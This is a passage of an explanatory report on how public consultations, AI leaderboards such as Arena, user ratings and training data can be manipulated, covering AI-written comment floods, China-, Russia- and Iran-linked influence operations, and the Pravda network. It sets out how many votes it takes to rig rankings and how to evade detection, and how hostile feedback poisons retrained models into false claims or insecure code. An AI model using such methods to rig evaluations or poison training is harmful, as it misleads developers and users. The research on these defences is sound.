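AI-written text alone doesn't hide a flood of comments. Someone who posts 90,000 different comments from three computers will still get caught. But a patient attacker can pay to avoid leaving such signs, and a state has more money to spend on this than an individual. Spotting the signs also requires technical data that usually only the organiser holds. Anybody could search the FCC's public comments for repeated text, but Maani and Gilmore could not get the data they needed to check the UK department's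 work.

Maani and Gilmore recommend stronger screening for bots and more explicit questions about conflicts of interest. They accept that limiting the number of responses per IP address, or using puzzles meant to be easy only for humans, would make an automated campaign harder but would not remove the motive for one. Identity checks could make such a campaign harder still, but would also deter some genuine respondents.

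### A tobacco company's AI writing tool

In 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked the public about tightening its rules on tobacco products and advertising. It received about 88,000 responses in a month, whereas such consultations usually attract fewer than 1,000. The Dutch broadcasters Pointer and NOS ran more than 65,000 of them through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram classified 35% as AI-written, according to Eunews' *Philip Morris rejects press claims it ‘rigged’ the EU tobacco consultation* (2026). It classified 71% of the 786 Dutch responses as AI-written.

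The journalists traced most of the AI-written Dutch responses to Your Voice, Your Choice, a website run by the tobacco company Philip Morris International. Posters in tobacco shops carried a QR code linking to the site. Visitors answered questions about their habits and what mattered to them, and the site's AI wrote a first-person comment for them to submit.

The questions pushed visitors toward opposing stricter rules. According to the National Committee Against Smoking's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026), only one of the eleven "important aspects" offered to visitors favoured stricter rules. In at least 50 cases, the tool added an argument against regulation that the user hadn't selected. The committee is a French anti-smoking group and hardly neutral, but these are specific findings from the Dutch investigation that others could check.

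Philip Morris replied that users had full control because they could edit the text and decide whether to send it. It accused anti-tobacco lobbyists of trying to discredit thousands of citizens whose views they disliked. Dutch News' *Philip Morris rebuked over AI campaign against EU tobacco rules* reports that the Dutch advertising watchdog later reprimanded the company for breaking the ban on tobacco advertising. That ruling doesn't settle whether the comments were genuine.

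These comments are difficult to classify. If real smokers pressed the button, each comment had a willing sender, unlike the broadband industry's comments. That would be brigading by real people, with some steering through the choice of arguments. A program like Pangram cannot settle the question, because at best it detects whether a person or a chatbot wrote the words. It would give the same result for a Portuguese shopkeeper's sincere complaint that a chatbot had reworded as for a comment whose arguments came from a company. It also doesn't identify the sponsor. The journalists found Philip Morris because it had advertised the tool in shops and put its name on the site in small print. A government that wanted to stay hidden could build the same tool and attribute it to an invented citizens' group.

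### Mistaking a sincere campaign for a fake one

An earlier EU consultation, on tobacco taxes, shows how hard it is to settle such a dispute without knowing who the senders are. It closed in autumn 2025 with 18,480 responses, most of them against higher taxes on vaping liquid and nicotine pouches. Impact Unfiltered, a consultancy that works against the tobacco industry, told Politico that thousands of the responses used terms the industry had created, such as "harm reduction" and "illicit trade". David Boublil, a tax official at the Commission, said that some responses were probably coordinated and did not necessarily represent individual views. Tobacco Reporter's *EU Suspects ‘Coordinated’ Interference in Tobacco Tax Feedback* adds that the suspect responses arrived in the final hours and included some believed to have been submitted falsely in the names of public health experts.

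*Disengaging from the stakeholders*, an opinion piece in The Critic that opposes the taxes, rejects most of this. It relies on an analysis by Clearing the Air, a website that favours safer nicotine products over bans. The website's journalists found little repeated text and no suspicious surges in submissions. They counted each of the two supposedly telltale phrases in fewer than 1,500 responses, while Impact Unfiltered had claimed more than 6,000. Respondents also needed an account with an email address and two-factor verification. Vapers and shopkeepers did urge one another to respond, as people on every side of such consultations do. According to Clearing the Air, 99.9% of the 473,461 responses to a 2021 EU consultation on corporate governance came through ready-made forms from campaign groups such as Friends of the Earth.

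Both sides have an interest in the answer, and neither has very good evidence. Shared vocabulary is weak evidence of coordination, because people who read the same websites pick up the same phrases, and "harm reduction" is an ordinary term in public health. The absence of repeated text is also weaker evidence against coordination than it was in 2017, because AI can write many comments without repeating itself. The two accounts even disagree about whether there was a late surge, which anyone with the submission times could check.

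The claim about impersonated experts is the easiest to test, because somebody could ask the experts. Asking the people named exposed the fake FCC comments, and an organiser can do the same with a random sample. Suppose 5% of 10,000 comments carry stolen names. If the organiser reaches 100 of the people named at random, the chance that at least one is a victim is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. The organiser must find their contact details independently, since an attacker could confirm a comment from an email address it had supplied. Some people will not reply, and the check would not detect a foreign government that pays willing citizens to comment. But unlike filters based on wording, it doesn't penalise people for using a template or agreeing with their friends.

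Mass campaigns are normal in public consultations. Maani and Gilmore cite an earlier UK consultation, on plain tobacco packaging, in which 665,989 of the 668,433 responses came from campaigns. A filter that removed every coordinated response would have left 2,444. People who sign a form letter may have thought about it for only a minute, but the same is often true of voters in an online poll, and the organisers of an alignment process would usually count those votes.

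### Weighing reasons and counting votes

Officials can tolerate form letters because they are not supposed to count them. In a consultation that weighs reasons, they can treat 440,000 copies of a comment as one argument and judge whether it is a good one. The number of copies shouldn't affect their answer. Collective Constitutional AI's moderators similarly removed duplicate statements. Mass submissions can still make useful comments hard to find, and the judge who ordered the FCC to release its data wrote that the process has failed if fake comments drown out the genuine ones.

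The number of fake responses matters in a process that counts votes. The bots in the UK consultation left all 27 of the form's text boxes blank and targeted a question that officials would report as a percentage. An open Polis conversation consists almost entirely of such questions, and its organisers publish the resulting scores as the public's view. If 90,835 fake votes reach the final count in a Polis conversation, nobody can judge them by the quality of their arguments instead, because votes don't contain arguments.

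An AI developer could therefore collect the reasons people give and ignore how many people give them. This would help against crude floods of comments, though a language model can also write thousands of different arguments and use up reviewers' time. It works best for arguments that are equally good whoever sends them, such as a point of law. A comment like "flavoured vapes got me off cigarettes" is useful only if the person exists. Much of what developers want to learn from the public is of this second kind, such as whether members of a religious minority find a chatbot's answer about their faith insulting, so developers need to know that those members are real.

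## State-linked influence operations aimed at the debate over AI

Foreign operators have already tried to influence what Americans think about AI, mostly through social media posts that hardly anyone read. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned for this, both probably belonging to people in China. OpenAI named the campaigns "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs". Outsiders can see the posts, but only OpenAI can read what the operators typed into ChatGPT, so no one else can check most of the evidence about who they were.

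### "Data Center Bandwagon" and electricity bills

The operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese. They used VPNs to hide their location because OpenAI does not allow access from China. OpenAI thinks they worked on the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. That would make the campaign state-linked, but it wouldn't show that anyone in the central government ordered it.

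The operators posed as Americans from various backgrounds and complained that data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models, were raising household electricity bills. Some of their comic strips were about capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. The operators drew on a real regional newspaper's report about the prices and asked ChatGPT to present data centres and AI as the source of the new demand. Accounts that were probably fake then posted the results on X with links to genuine news stories. Fact-checking would not have exposed the campaign, because the main deception was about who was posting.

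The same operators also wrote to Chinese people living abroad. They posed as immigrants, workers, students, mothers, clerks and investors in the US, and urged a YouTuber who had been a police officer in China to talk about America's "dark side". These personas matter to anyone running a public vote because they closely resemble the mix of people a consultation hopes to attract.

The operators used ChatGPT to polish their work reports. In one report, about Facebook, they recommended building believable everyday personas, having them interact so that support looked spontaneous, and keeping backup accounts. They also advised separating the accounts' activity so that Facebook wouldn't notice the coordination. However, OpenAI found no evidence that the data-centre posts had spread meaningfully beyond the campaign's own accounts.

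### "Tech and Tariffs" and the attack on OpenAI

The Tech and Tariffs operators wanted short comments and political cartoons accusing the US of using tariffs to dominate world technology. They specified that the cartoons show President Trump but not China or its leader, Xi Jinping. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* describes a cartoon in which Trump swings a mallet marked "Tech Dominance" at a wall marked "Global Future". The operators ordered comments in bulk in languages including English, Italian and Japanese, with strict length limits and a chatty tone.

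The evidence of a government link is weaker here and, besides the language and the VPNs, consists mainly of vocabulary. The operators used terms typical of China's public security system when they asked for assessments of the risk that protests, petitions and police incidents posed to public opinion. One described the accounts as a "water army", a Chinese expression for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators belonged to.

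OpenAI also linked these accounts to others on X that claimed hackers had compromised their ChatGPT data, which the company says was false. The two sets of accounts interacted repeatedly, and once both quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. Every account that quoted it was created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. This is decent evidence that one group ran them all, but it doesn't identify the group. OpenAI compared the episode to a 2022 campaign in which a China-linked network attacked Lynas, a mining company that planned to process rare earths in Texas. Both campaigns targeted private companies in industries that China's government had made a priority.

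### The Breakout Scale

To describe how far a campaign has spread, OpenAI uses a scale that Ben Nimmo, who now leads its threat investigations, devised before joining the company. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, sorts influence operations into six categories:

| Category | How far the operation gets |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
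| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

OpenAI put Tech and Tariffs in Category One. Most of the posts it found had little or no visible engagement, and no genuine account with a large following repeated the story about stolen ChatGPT data. OpenAI did not assign Data Center Bandwagon a category but described the response to it in similar terms.

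The scale measures where a message spreads, which researchers can observe within days, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. A Category One campaign, which stayed where its operators put it, may still have persuaded a few readers, and a Category Four campaign may have persuaded nobody.

### OpenAI's stake and the dispute over foreign influence

OpenAI has a stake in this debate. It needs data centres for its own models, and its report calls AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership". The accounts it investigated had also targeted the company. OpenAI benefits from evidence that some opposition to data centres comes from China. Its finding that the Chinese campaign failed is easier to believe because it helps the company less. Nimmo also told reporters that the debate "existed already".

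Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, expected OpenAI's report to fuel claims of foreign meddling by Republicans and supporters of AI. Some of these claims already went much further than OpenAI's. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality who has invested in a giant data centre planned for Utah, had said that two local organisations were opposing it on behalf of the Chinese government. Brumfiel (2026), in *The theory taking the rich by storm*, asked them about the accusation. Gabi Finlayson of Elevate Strategies, a political consultancy, replied that nobody paid the firm to make content, "let alone any foreign government". Alliance for a Better Utah, a nonprofit that O'Leary linked to millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party, had a total income of about $200,000 in 2024, similar to earlier years. O'Leary later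 admitted he had no evidence, and now faces a defamation lawsuit.

American opinion turned against data centres around the time of the Chinese campaign, which was active in the winter of 2025–26. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, cites polls by the news site Heatmap in which voters were evenly split in August 2025 and 71% opposed a nearby data centre by the following May. The campaign's posts had almost no readers, so they cannot explain a swing of that size. Masley, who generally favours growth and building, attributes the swing to American media coverage and ordinary local politics. He mentions a possible exception in one or two places, where fringe groups funded by a billionaire he calls aligned with the Chinese Communist Party helped angry residents block projects.

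In the summer of 2026, the security company Alethea found Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources amplifying American complaints about data centres, and warned of stalled permits and abandoned projects. Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, accepts that the posts are real but disputes Alethea's conclusions. Most of Alethea's examples were translations or reposts of American journalism, often for readers outside the US. Chinese state media, for instance, covered fears about electricity bills that Reuters and the New York Times had already reported. Alethea told Richards that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact".

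Richards also points out that dissent becomes easier to dismiss once someone has tied it to a foreign power. In an alignment process, if a thousand people asked for a rule that the developer disliked, the developer would be tempted to point to a few dozen Chinese accounts among them and set the whole request aside. To justify that, the developer should have to show which votes were fake and what the result would have been without them.

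### A false research centre and seven invented journalists

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two operations that got much further than the Chinese ones. Russians ran one of them in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They controlled a body called the Social Research Center through an invented director, "Mia Clark". The centre presented itself as a research platform on relations between India and Latin America, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). It hired local people, who produced much of its published work and apparently did not know that their employers were Russian.

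The same operators forged "leaked" documents and audio recordings. In one recording, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this.

The operators' most successful trick apparently needed very few accounts. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru. They persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet and then a Polish one covered one of these events, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament proposed banning Bandera's supporters from entering Poland.

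OpenAI rated this operation a five, the highest rating it had given. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, notes that few earlier campaigns rose above a one or two. A school event is arguably the "concrete action" that defines Category Six, so the boundary between Categories Five and Six is unclear. The operators' accounts of their success also need checking, because OpenAI found that they took credit for events they did not cause.

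The Iranian operation, which OpenAI rated a four, published articles about the war between the US and Iran under the names of seven invented journalists. About a dozen small and medium-sized outlets carried nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026, and one outlet had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators also posted batches of comments on the war in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies. The planted articles could reach a much larger audience than the comments.

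OpenAI did not attribute either operation to a government. The Russian operators showed a strong interest in Politology, reportedly a successor to the influence business of Yevgeny Prigozhin, who founded the Wagner mercenary group. The Iranian activity looked like the work of a company hired by an unknown client.

### How a false institute could reach an alignment process

Conveners often need outside experts to brief participants, suggest opening statements or comment on a draft. Suppose the company consulting on the disputed island chooses 100 citizens at random and invites eight organisations to brief them. A government that plants one citizen gets only one vote in a hundred, but if it plants one organisation, it gets an eighth of the briefing time and all 100 citizens hear its arguments. The citizens then vote in good faith, so the voting data looks normal. Neither identity checks nor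 random selection of participants would prevent this kind of steering.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, describes the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community based in Israel. ChatGPT users in Russia promoted it on five platforms. Its website listed scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, and offered a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia and marked down Western countries. An index like that would be useful for manipulating a democratic alignment process, because participants who see a ranking in their briefing may take it for a neutral fact. OpenAI put the campaign at the low end of Category Three.

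A convener could have caught this institute in an afternoon. OpenAI examined 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copies of other people's work. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the institute's site listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. The site names no founder or leader. The institute has disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings in an unsigned statement.

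The Social Research Center would have been much harder to catch. Its staff were real, much of its research was original, and an employee who answered the phone would have sincerely denied any Russian connection. The convener would have had to find out who paid the salaries and who made the decisions. OpenAI discovered this only because the operators used ChatGPT to write internal reports about wages, hiring and firing.

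There is no sign that either body tried to join a consultation on AI. But a few real people in Israel may have represented the Burke Institute at conferences, and OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. Conveners can limit the damage from an undetected false witness by publishing every briefing before the vote and inviting organisations that disagree with one another.

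### The forecast of manufactured consensus

All of these operations needed people to write prompts, manage accounts and report to their bosses. In their January 2026 *Science* paper, Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI swarms could do much of that work with minimal supervision.

Their main worry is synthetic consensus, in which coordinated accounts make it look as though many different people agree. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. A swarm could place personas in communities that rarely talk to each other and have each persona argue for the same conclusion in the local style. Members of every community would then see support from all sides. Some would adopt the view and repeat it, making part of the false consensus real. Agreement among many people is normally good evidence because they reached their views separately, but a thousand personas under one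 operator provide no more evidence than the operator alone.

Polis and similar systems treat agreement between opposing groups as a sign that a statement has broad support. A swarm could fake that agreement by dividing its personas between the groups. In the example based on Anthropic's experiment, 61 extra votes in each of two groups were enough to add a rule. A convener can hide the running results until voting closes, which at least stops the false consensus from influencing genuine voters.

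Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on conditions such as whether a platform rewards coordinated messages. As defences, they recommend constant monitoring for coordination that is unlikely to be accidental, public audits of that monitoring, and simulated swarms to test it. They concede that attackers could train a swarm to behave like a genuine grassroots campaign, so they aim to make attacks more expensive rather than impossible.

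### What the record says about persuasion

OpenAI said that the Russian and Iranian operations it exposed in 2026 "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some tasks easier. The operations it exposed that year don't look like swarms. AI-generated fakes were a minority of the Russian operators' work. AI seems to have mattered more to the Iranian operation. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the Iranian operators write articles authentic enough for real outlets to publish, which they would have struggled to do a few years ago.

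This record is probably skewed towards careless operators, because OpenAI can only catch people who use ChatGPT. It reported in February 2026 that China's strategy for such operations emphasises Chinese models running on the operators' own computers, and OpenAI's logs would not show a swarm run that way.

It is unclear whether these operations change minds. The best-known precedent, the Twitter campaign that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran around the 2016 US election, offers little evidence that they do. Researchers cited by Schroeder and colleagues found that 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, and that AI could remove the limits on cost and speed that come with human staff. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can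 increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but considers it an open question whether they influence public opinion.

Language models have shifted people's deep-seated beliefs in laboratory experiments, but the participants had agreed to read what the model wrote. On social media, an operator has to get people's attention first, and the Chinese campaigns and the Iranian comments failed to do so. Making text easier to produce doesn't solve this problem, and may make it worse if everyone else produces more text too. A swarm might solve it by joining communities and building relationships over months, but none of the 2026 operations shows one doing so.

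### No alignment process among the targets

None of the operations in OpenAI's June and August reports targeted a democratic alignment process, and press accounts of the October report mention no such target. The operators wrote about electricity bills, tariffs, Ukraine and Iran. They are not known to have joined a panel, voted on a chatbot's rules or lobbied the people who write them. The closest case Schroeder and colleagues describe is the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which appears to publish articles so that AI models will be trained on them, and so bypasses public participation.

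This is only weak evidence that nobody has attacked such a process. Few such processes have taken place, most were short, and OpenAI's investigators were examining misuse of ChatGPT, not the voting records of civic websites. The operations do show that people working for foreign interests, in one case probably for provincial governments, have the personas, software and motive to interfere in arguments about AI.

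### Why low reach matters less in a small vote

A campaign that fails on social media could still succeed on a voting site, because it wouldn't need to persuade anyone. Suppose an operator has 200 fake accounts on X, and ten people read each one's posts. Even if one reader in a hundred changes their mind, which is generous, the operator has won over 20 people in a country of more than 300 million. Now suppose the same 200 accounts join an open vote with 1,000 genuine participants, 600 of whom support a statement. If all the fake accounts vote against it, its support falls from 60% to 50%.

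An account with no followers has almost no influence on X, but if a voting site is open enough for it to join, its vote counts as much as anyone else's. The accounts that spread the false story about ChatGPT data had few followers and few posts, and X seems to have suspended all of those that OpenAI checked, without needing OpenAI's help. A civic group with three volunteer moderators has no security team comparable to X's.

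The Breakout Scale would give little warning of such an attack. During voting, the operation would involve one community on one platform, which would put it in Category One. It would jump to Category Six only if the developer adopted the operator's rule and somebody connected that rule to the fake votes. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes a related criticism, that the scale works for campaigns meant to go viral but is limited when an operation doesn't need wide exposure. It quotes Anthropic, which called for additional measures in 2025 after finding a company that used its Claude model to run political personas for paying clients. Those personas were meant to build relationships and become part of communities.

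For a vote, the organiser can measure the effect more directly by removing the suspect accounts and recounting. In the UK vaping consultation, removing the bots turned a large majority against the restrictions into a large majority in favour. The method depends on finding the fake accounts first. If the organiser is unsure which accounts are fake, it can recount with stricter and looser definitions of "suspect", and treat any rule that passes under one but fails under another as undecided.

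## Open ratings and user feedback that train or rank AI models

An influence operator can try to manipulate AI models even when no developer is holding a vote. The public already affects AI models by rating their answers, and anyone who publishes text online may affect them too, because developers train models on web pages.

An early attack of this kind targeted Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and that learned from its conversations with users. Users of the message board 4chan taught it offensive language, which it then repeated unprompted. According to one entry in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, when someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". Another entry records that Microsoft suspended Tay within 16 hours, after more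 than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

Real people brigaded Tay, with no sign of a government behind them. Tay was unusually exposed because it learned from conversations as they happened. Developers who train on ratings now usually collect them first and retrain periodically, so they have a chance to catch an attack before it affects users.

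### How votes become a ranking

The best-known site for rating AI models is Arena, which began in 2023 as a University of California, Berkeley, research project called Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. In June 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million total votes. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion that October, according to the Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026). By then, Arena had also added a preliminary alignment ranking, which covers whether a model does things nobody asked for or falsely claims to have finished a task. Companies advertise high ranks, so they have a reason to build models that Arena's voters like.

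Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. On the chess-style scale it uses, the expected chance that model A beats model B is:

1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison, and a 100-point lead raises the leader's chance to 64%. The software calculates the scores that best fit all the votes at once, so a vote can help a model that wasn't part of the comparison. For example, if an attacker's favourite is just below model B and the attacker votes for a weaker model against B, B's score falls and the favourite may overtake it.

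Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, trace this weakness to the fact that fitting scores this way amounts to a Borda count, an old voting rule in which a candidate earns a point for every rival a voter ranks lower. Kiribati uses the Borda count for some elections, and researchers have documented tactical voting and tactical nominations there. Nauru gives a voter's first choice one point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point and so on, and the same tactics seem to work far less well there.

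### How many votes it takes to rig the ranking

An attacker first has to recognise the unnamed models. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google and four universities, reports that simple software could identify a chosen model from the wording of its answers with more than 95% accuracy. In the paper's simulated attack, which used 1.7 million real Arena votes, moving a model from fifth place to first took 3,127 hostile votes, and moving one from 129th to 125th took 381. The simulated attacker voted only when the chosen model appeared, which was rare, so reaching first place also required about 206,000 prompts, which Arena would have a good chance of noticing.

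Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who voted in every comparison in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. With 20,000 extra votes, just over 1% of the total, the models the attacker was promoting rose about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only on them. They still rose five or six places when they never appeared in a comparison. But this attacker knew which models it was judging. In a smaller test with 25 models, where software had to guess which models were being compared, the average gain was three to five places.

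Fleisig and colleagues worked with about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 extra votes, and 10,000 could lift a model by as many as 20 places. The number of extra votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of genuine votes. If the same share holds for Arena's main text ranking, which has more than 5 million votes, a small gain there could take up to 100,000 extra votes. Arena's code and search rankings are closer in size to the one the researchers tested. The models that rose most easily had many rivals with only slightly higher scores, so a jump of 20 places can reflect a small change in score.

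An attacker can also change the ranking without casting dishonest votes. Fleisig and colleagues raised one model, Reka Core, from 33rd place to 18th by adding comparisons in Hungarian, a language in which it did well. The voters in those comparisons had picked the answers they preferred, so a filter that looks for dishonest votes wouldn't catch this kind of steering. Someone able to submit models could also raise a model's rank by entering copies of rivals it usually beats. Combining the two methods raised one model by 45 places.

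All three teams ran simulations and did not manipulate the live ranking. In January 2025 Arena said it knew of no attempt to rig it. Someone has claimed in an online forum to have rigged it and made at least $10,000 by betting on the result, but the claim is unverified. A company promoting its own model has the clearest motive. A government might also want to raise the rank of a national champion's model, though a higher rank wouldn't in itself change what a chatbot says about a disputed island. The rank would matter more if other developers copied the behaviour of the top model.

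Arena's ranking may be skewed even if nobody cheats. According to The Decoder, the 2025 study *The Leaderboard Illusion* argued that opaque procedures favour large providers such as OpenAI, Google and Meta. One complaint was about private testing before a model's release. Arena disputed the findings but promised to state explicitly that every provider may test several versions before release.

### Defences against rigged votes

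The Google and university team estimated that an attack on an undefended site would cost about $440, nearly all of it to train the software that recognises models. Arena already used bot protection, limits on each user's activity and checks for malicious users. After the team reported the problem, Arena began adding logins and reCAPTCHA tests, which make an attacker pay for more accounts and for each action.

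Arena can also compare each person's votes with those of typical users. An attacker can get around this by voting in line with the public ranking whenever the targeted model isn't involved. The team's answer was to publish slightly wrong scores, so that anyone whose votes followed them would stand out. Larger errors make attackers easier to catch but make the ranking less useful to everyone else. Min and colleagues found that one of their attackers could cut its chance of detection to 20% by casting about a fifth of its votes normally, while losing less than 15% of its gain.

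Another defence is to discard surprising votes. Min and colleagues tried ignoring every vote against a model whose past results gave it more than a 70% chance of winning. Their attackers still gained six or seven places in the ranking. The filter also unfairly discards honest votes for the underdog, which could make up nearly 30% of the votes in such a pairing.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest giving different languages and topics equal weight, so that a burst of Hungarian prompts counts for less. They also tested a formula, inspired by Nauru's voting system, that gives more weight to wins by strong models. It reduced the largest gain in rank from adding copies of other models to 8 places, down from 15, but the average gain rose slightly. Unlike bridging, neither change would require support from people who usually disagree.

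The Google and university team concedes that none of these defences would stop a well-funded attacker from hiring people to vote from their own accounts.

### How a thumbs-up can enter training

A developer can also train a model directly on its users' ratings. When someone presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the developer can store the prompt, the answer and the rating. It can then train the model to be more likely to give answers like those people approved of and less likely to give answers like those they disapproved of. In a common variant, the developer first trains a separate model to predict people's ratings, then uses those predictions to train the chatbot.

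*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI companies often collect this feedback from ordinary users as well as paid raters. The paper cites OpenAI's 2025 disclosure about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with people, as an example of what can go wrong even without an attacker.

Hillel and colleagues simulated a hostile user who could only send prompts to a model and rate its replies. The user got the model to produce false statements or insecure code and approved those answers. The researchers then mixed these ratings with ordinary feedback and retrained the model.

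| What the attacker wanted | Hostile examples | How often the retrained model complied |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a false claim about an invented animal | 200 of 2,000 | 51% to 65%, up from 5% |
| Choose a fake financial headline | 200 of 2,000 | 81%, up from 34% |
| Choose a fake financial headline | 100 among 10,000 genuine ones | 73%, up from 34% |
| Write insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | 60% |
| State a false claim in its own words | Up to 40% of 5,000 | Little or no effect |
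| State a false claim in its own words | 5,000 of 10,000 | 16% |

In the "choose" tests, the model picked between two answers. People rarely use chatbots that way, so the last three rows are a better guide to the danger. Planting a false fact took a very large amount of hostile feedback, but 200 examples were enough to encourage a bad coding habit. Hillel and colleagues suggest that feedback can bring out something a model can already do more easily than it can overwrite a fact the model has learned. Any chatbot can already decline to discuss a topic or call it "complicated", so hostile ratings might make it evasive about a disputed island more easily than they could teach it a false date, but nobody tested this.

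Genuine feedback diluted the attack less than one might expect, because the hostile examples all pushed the model in one direction while the ordinary ones were about other things and didn't counteract them. Developers therefore can't rely on having many honest users for protection. They would do better to limit how much any one account can contribute and to test the retrained model on sensitive questions before release.

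None of the experiments retrained a deployed product. Hillel and colleagues used two small open models, and tested GPT-5 only to see whether it would produce the false statements on request. Commercial systems may have safeguards that the researchers couldn't examine. The result also depended on the training method. With a second method, the model chose the false claim only about 11% of the time. Hillel and colleagues describe this as comparable to the first result, but it is far lower. An earlier study, *FDI* (2024), demonstrated an attack on code-writing tools through user feedback.

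### What it costs to make lying pointless

A developer could choose a training rule that gives people no reason to be dishonest, instead of trying to find dishonest ratings. Suppose five people say how cautious a chatbot should be, from 0 to 10, and their honest answers are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The average is 4. If the person who wants 6 says 10 instead, the average rises to 4.8, closer to what they want. If the developer uses the median, or middle answer, the result stays at 4 and exaggerating gains that person nothing.

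A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved that two existing methods of training on diverse ratings are not strategyproof. For one of them, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case by claiming a strong preference about something that nobody, including the rater, cares about. They also note that standard training on ratings implicitly uses the Borda count, as Arena's ranking does.

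Full protection against manipulation can greatly reduce raters' average satisfaction. With *k* raters, any strategyproof method can in the worst case achieve no more than 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction, or a thousandth for 1,000 raters. The proof builds on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. That voter may disagree with everyone else, and both options may be terrible.

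This limit applies to rules that must work for every possible set of preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues do much better by assuming that the model's traits can vary independently, so a chatbot could, for example, become more formal without also becoming more cautious. Their method estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median for each trait, and chooses the behaviour that does best under a cautious reading of the estimates. It is approximately strategyproof, meaning that a rater can still gain a little by lying, but this gain shrinks as each rater judges more examples.

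The method needs a lot of data. Leaving out constants and a factor for how well the examples cover the possible behaviours, its shortfall from the best result is at most about:

√(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*)

Here *d* is the number of traits and *n* is the number of comparisons each person makes. More raters shrink the first term but enlarge the second. To keep the second term constant when the number of raters doubles, each one must make four times as many comparisons. A paid panel might do this, but people who occasionally press a thumbs-up button probably won't.

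The median also doesn't protect against fake accounts. If 200 of them join 1,000 honest raters and all ask for maximum caution, the median moves to the 60th percentile of the honest answers. A strategyproof rule stops one person from gaining by exaggeration, but the developer still has to make sure that each account belongs to a different person.

### The Pravda network and planted text

The Pravda network probably tries to influence AI models by publishing articles rather than by submitting ratings. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes about 150 websites that republish material from sources such as Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) puts the network's 2024 output at 3.6 million articles. Few people seem to read the sites, and The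 Decoder reported that one of them has fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded that the network was probably aimed at AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming", after the large language models behind chatbots.

Planted text can reach a chatbot in two ways. A developer may include it in the training data, in which case it can influence answers until the developer retrains or replaces the model. Or the chatbot may retrieve it through a web search while answering a question, in which case the influence lasts only while the page is online and ranks highly in search results.

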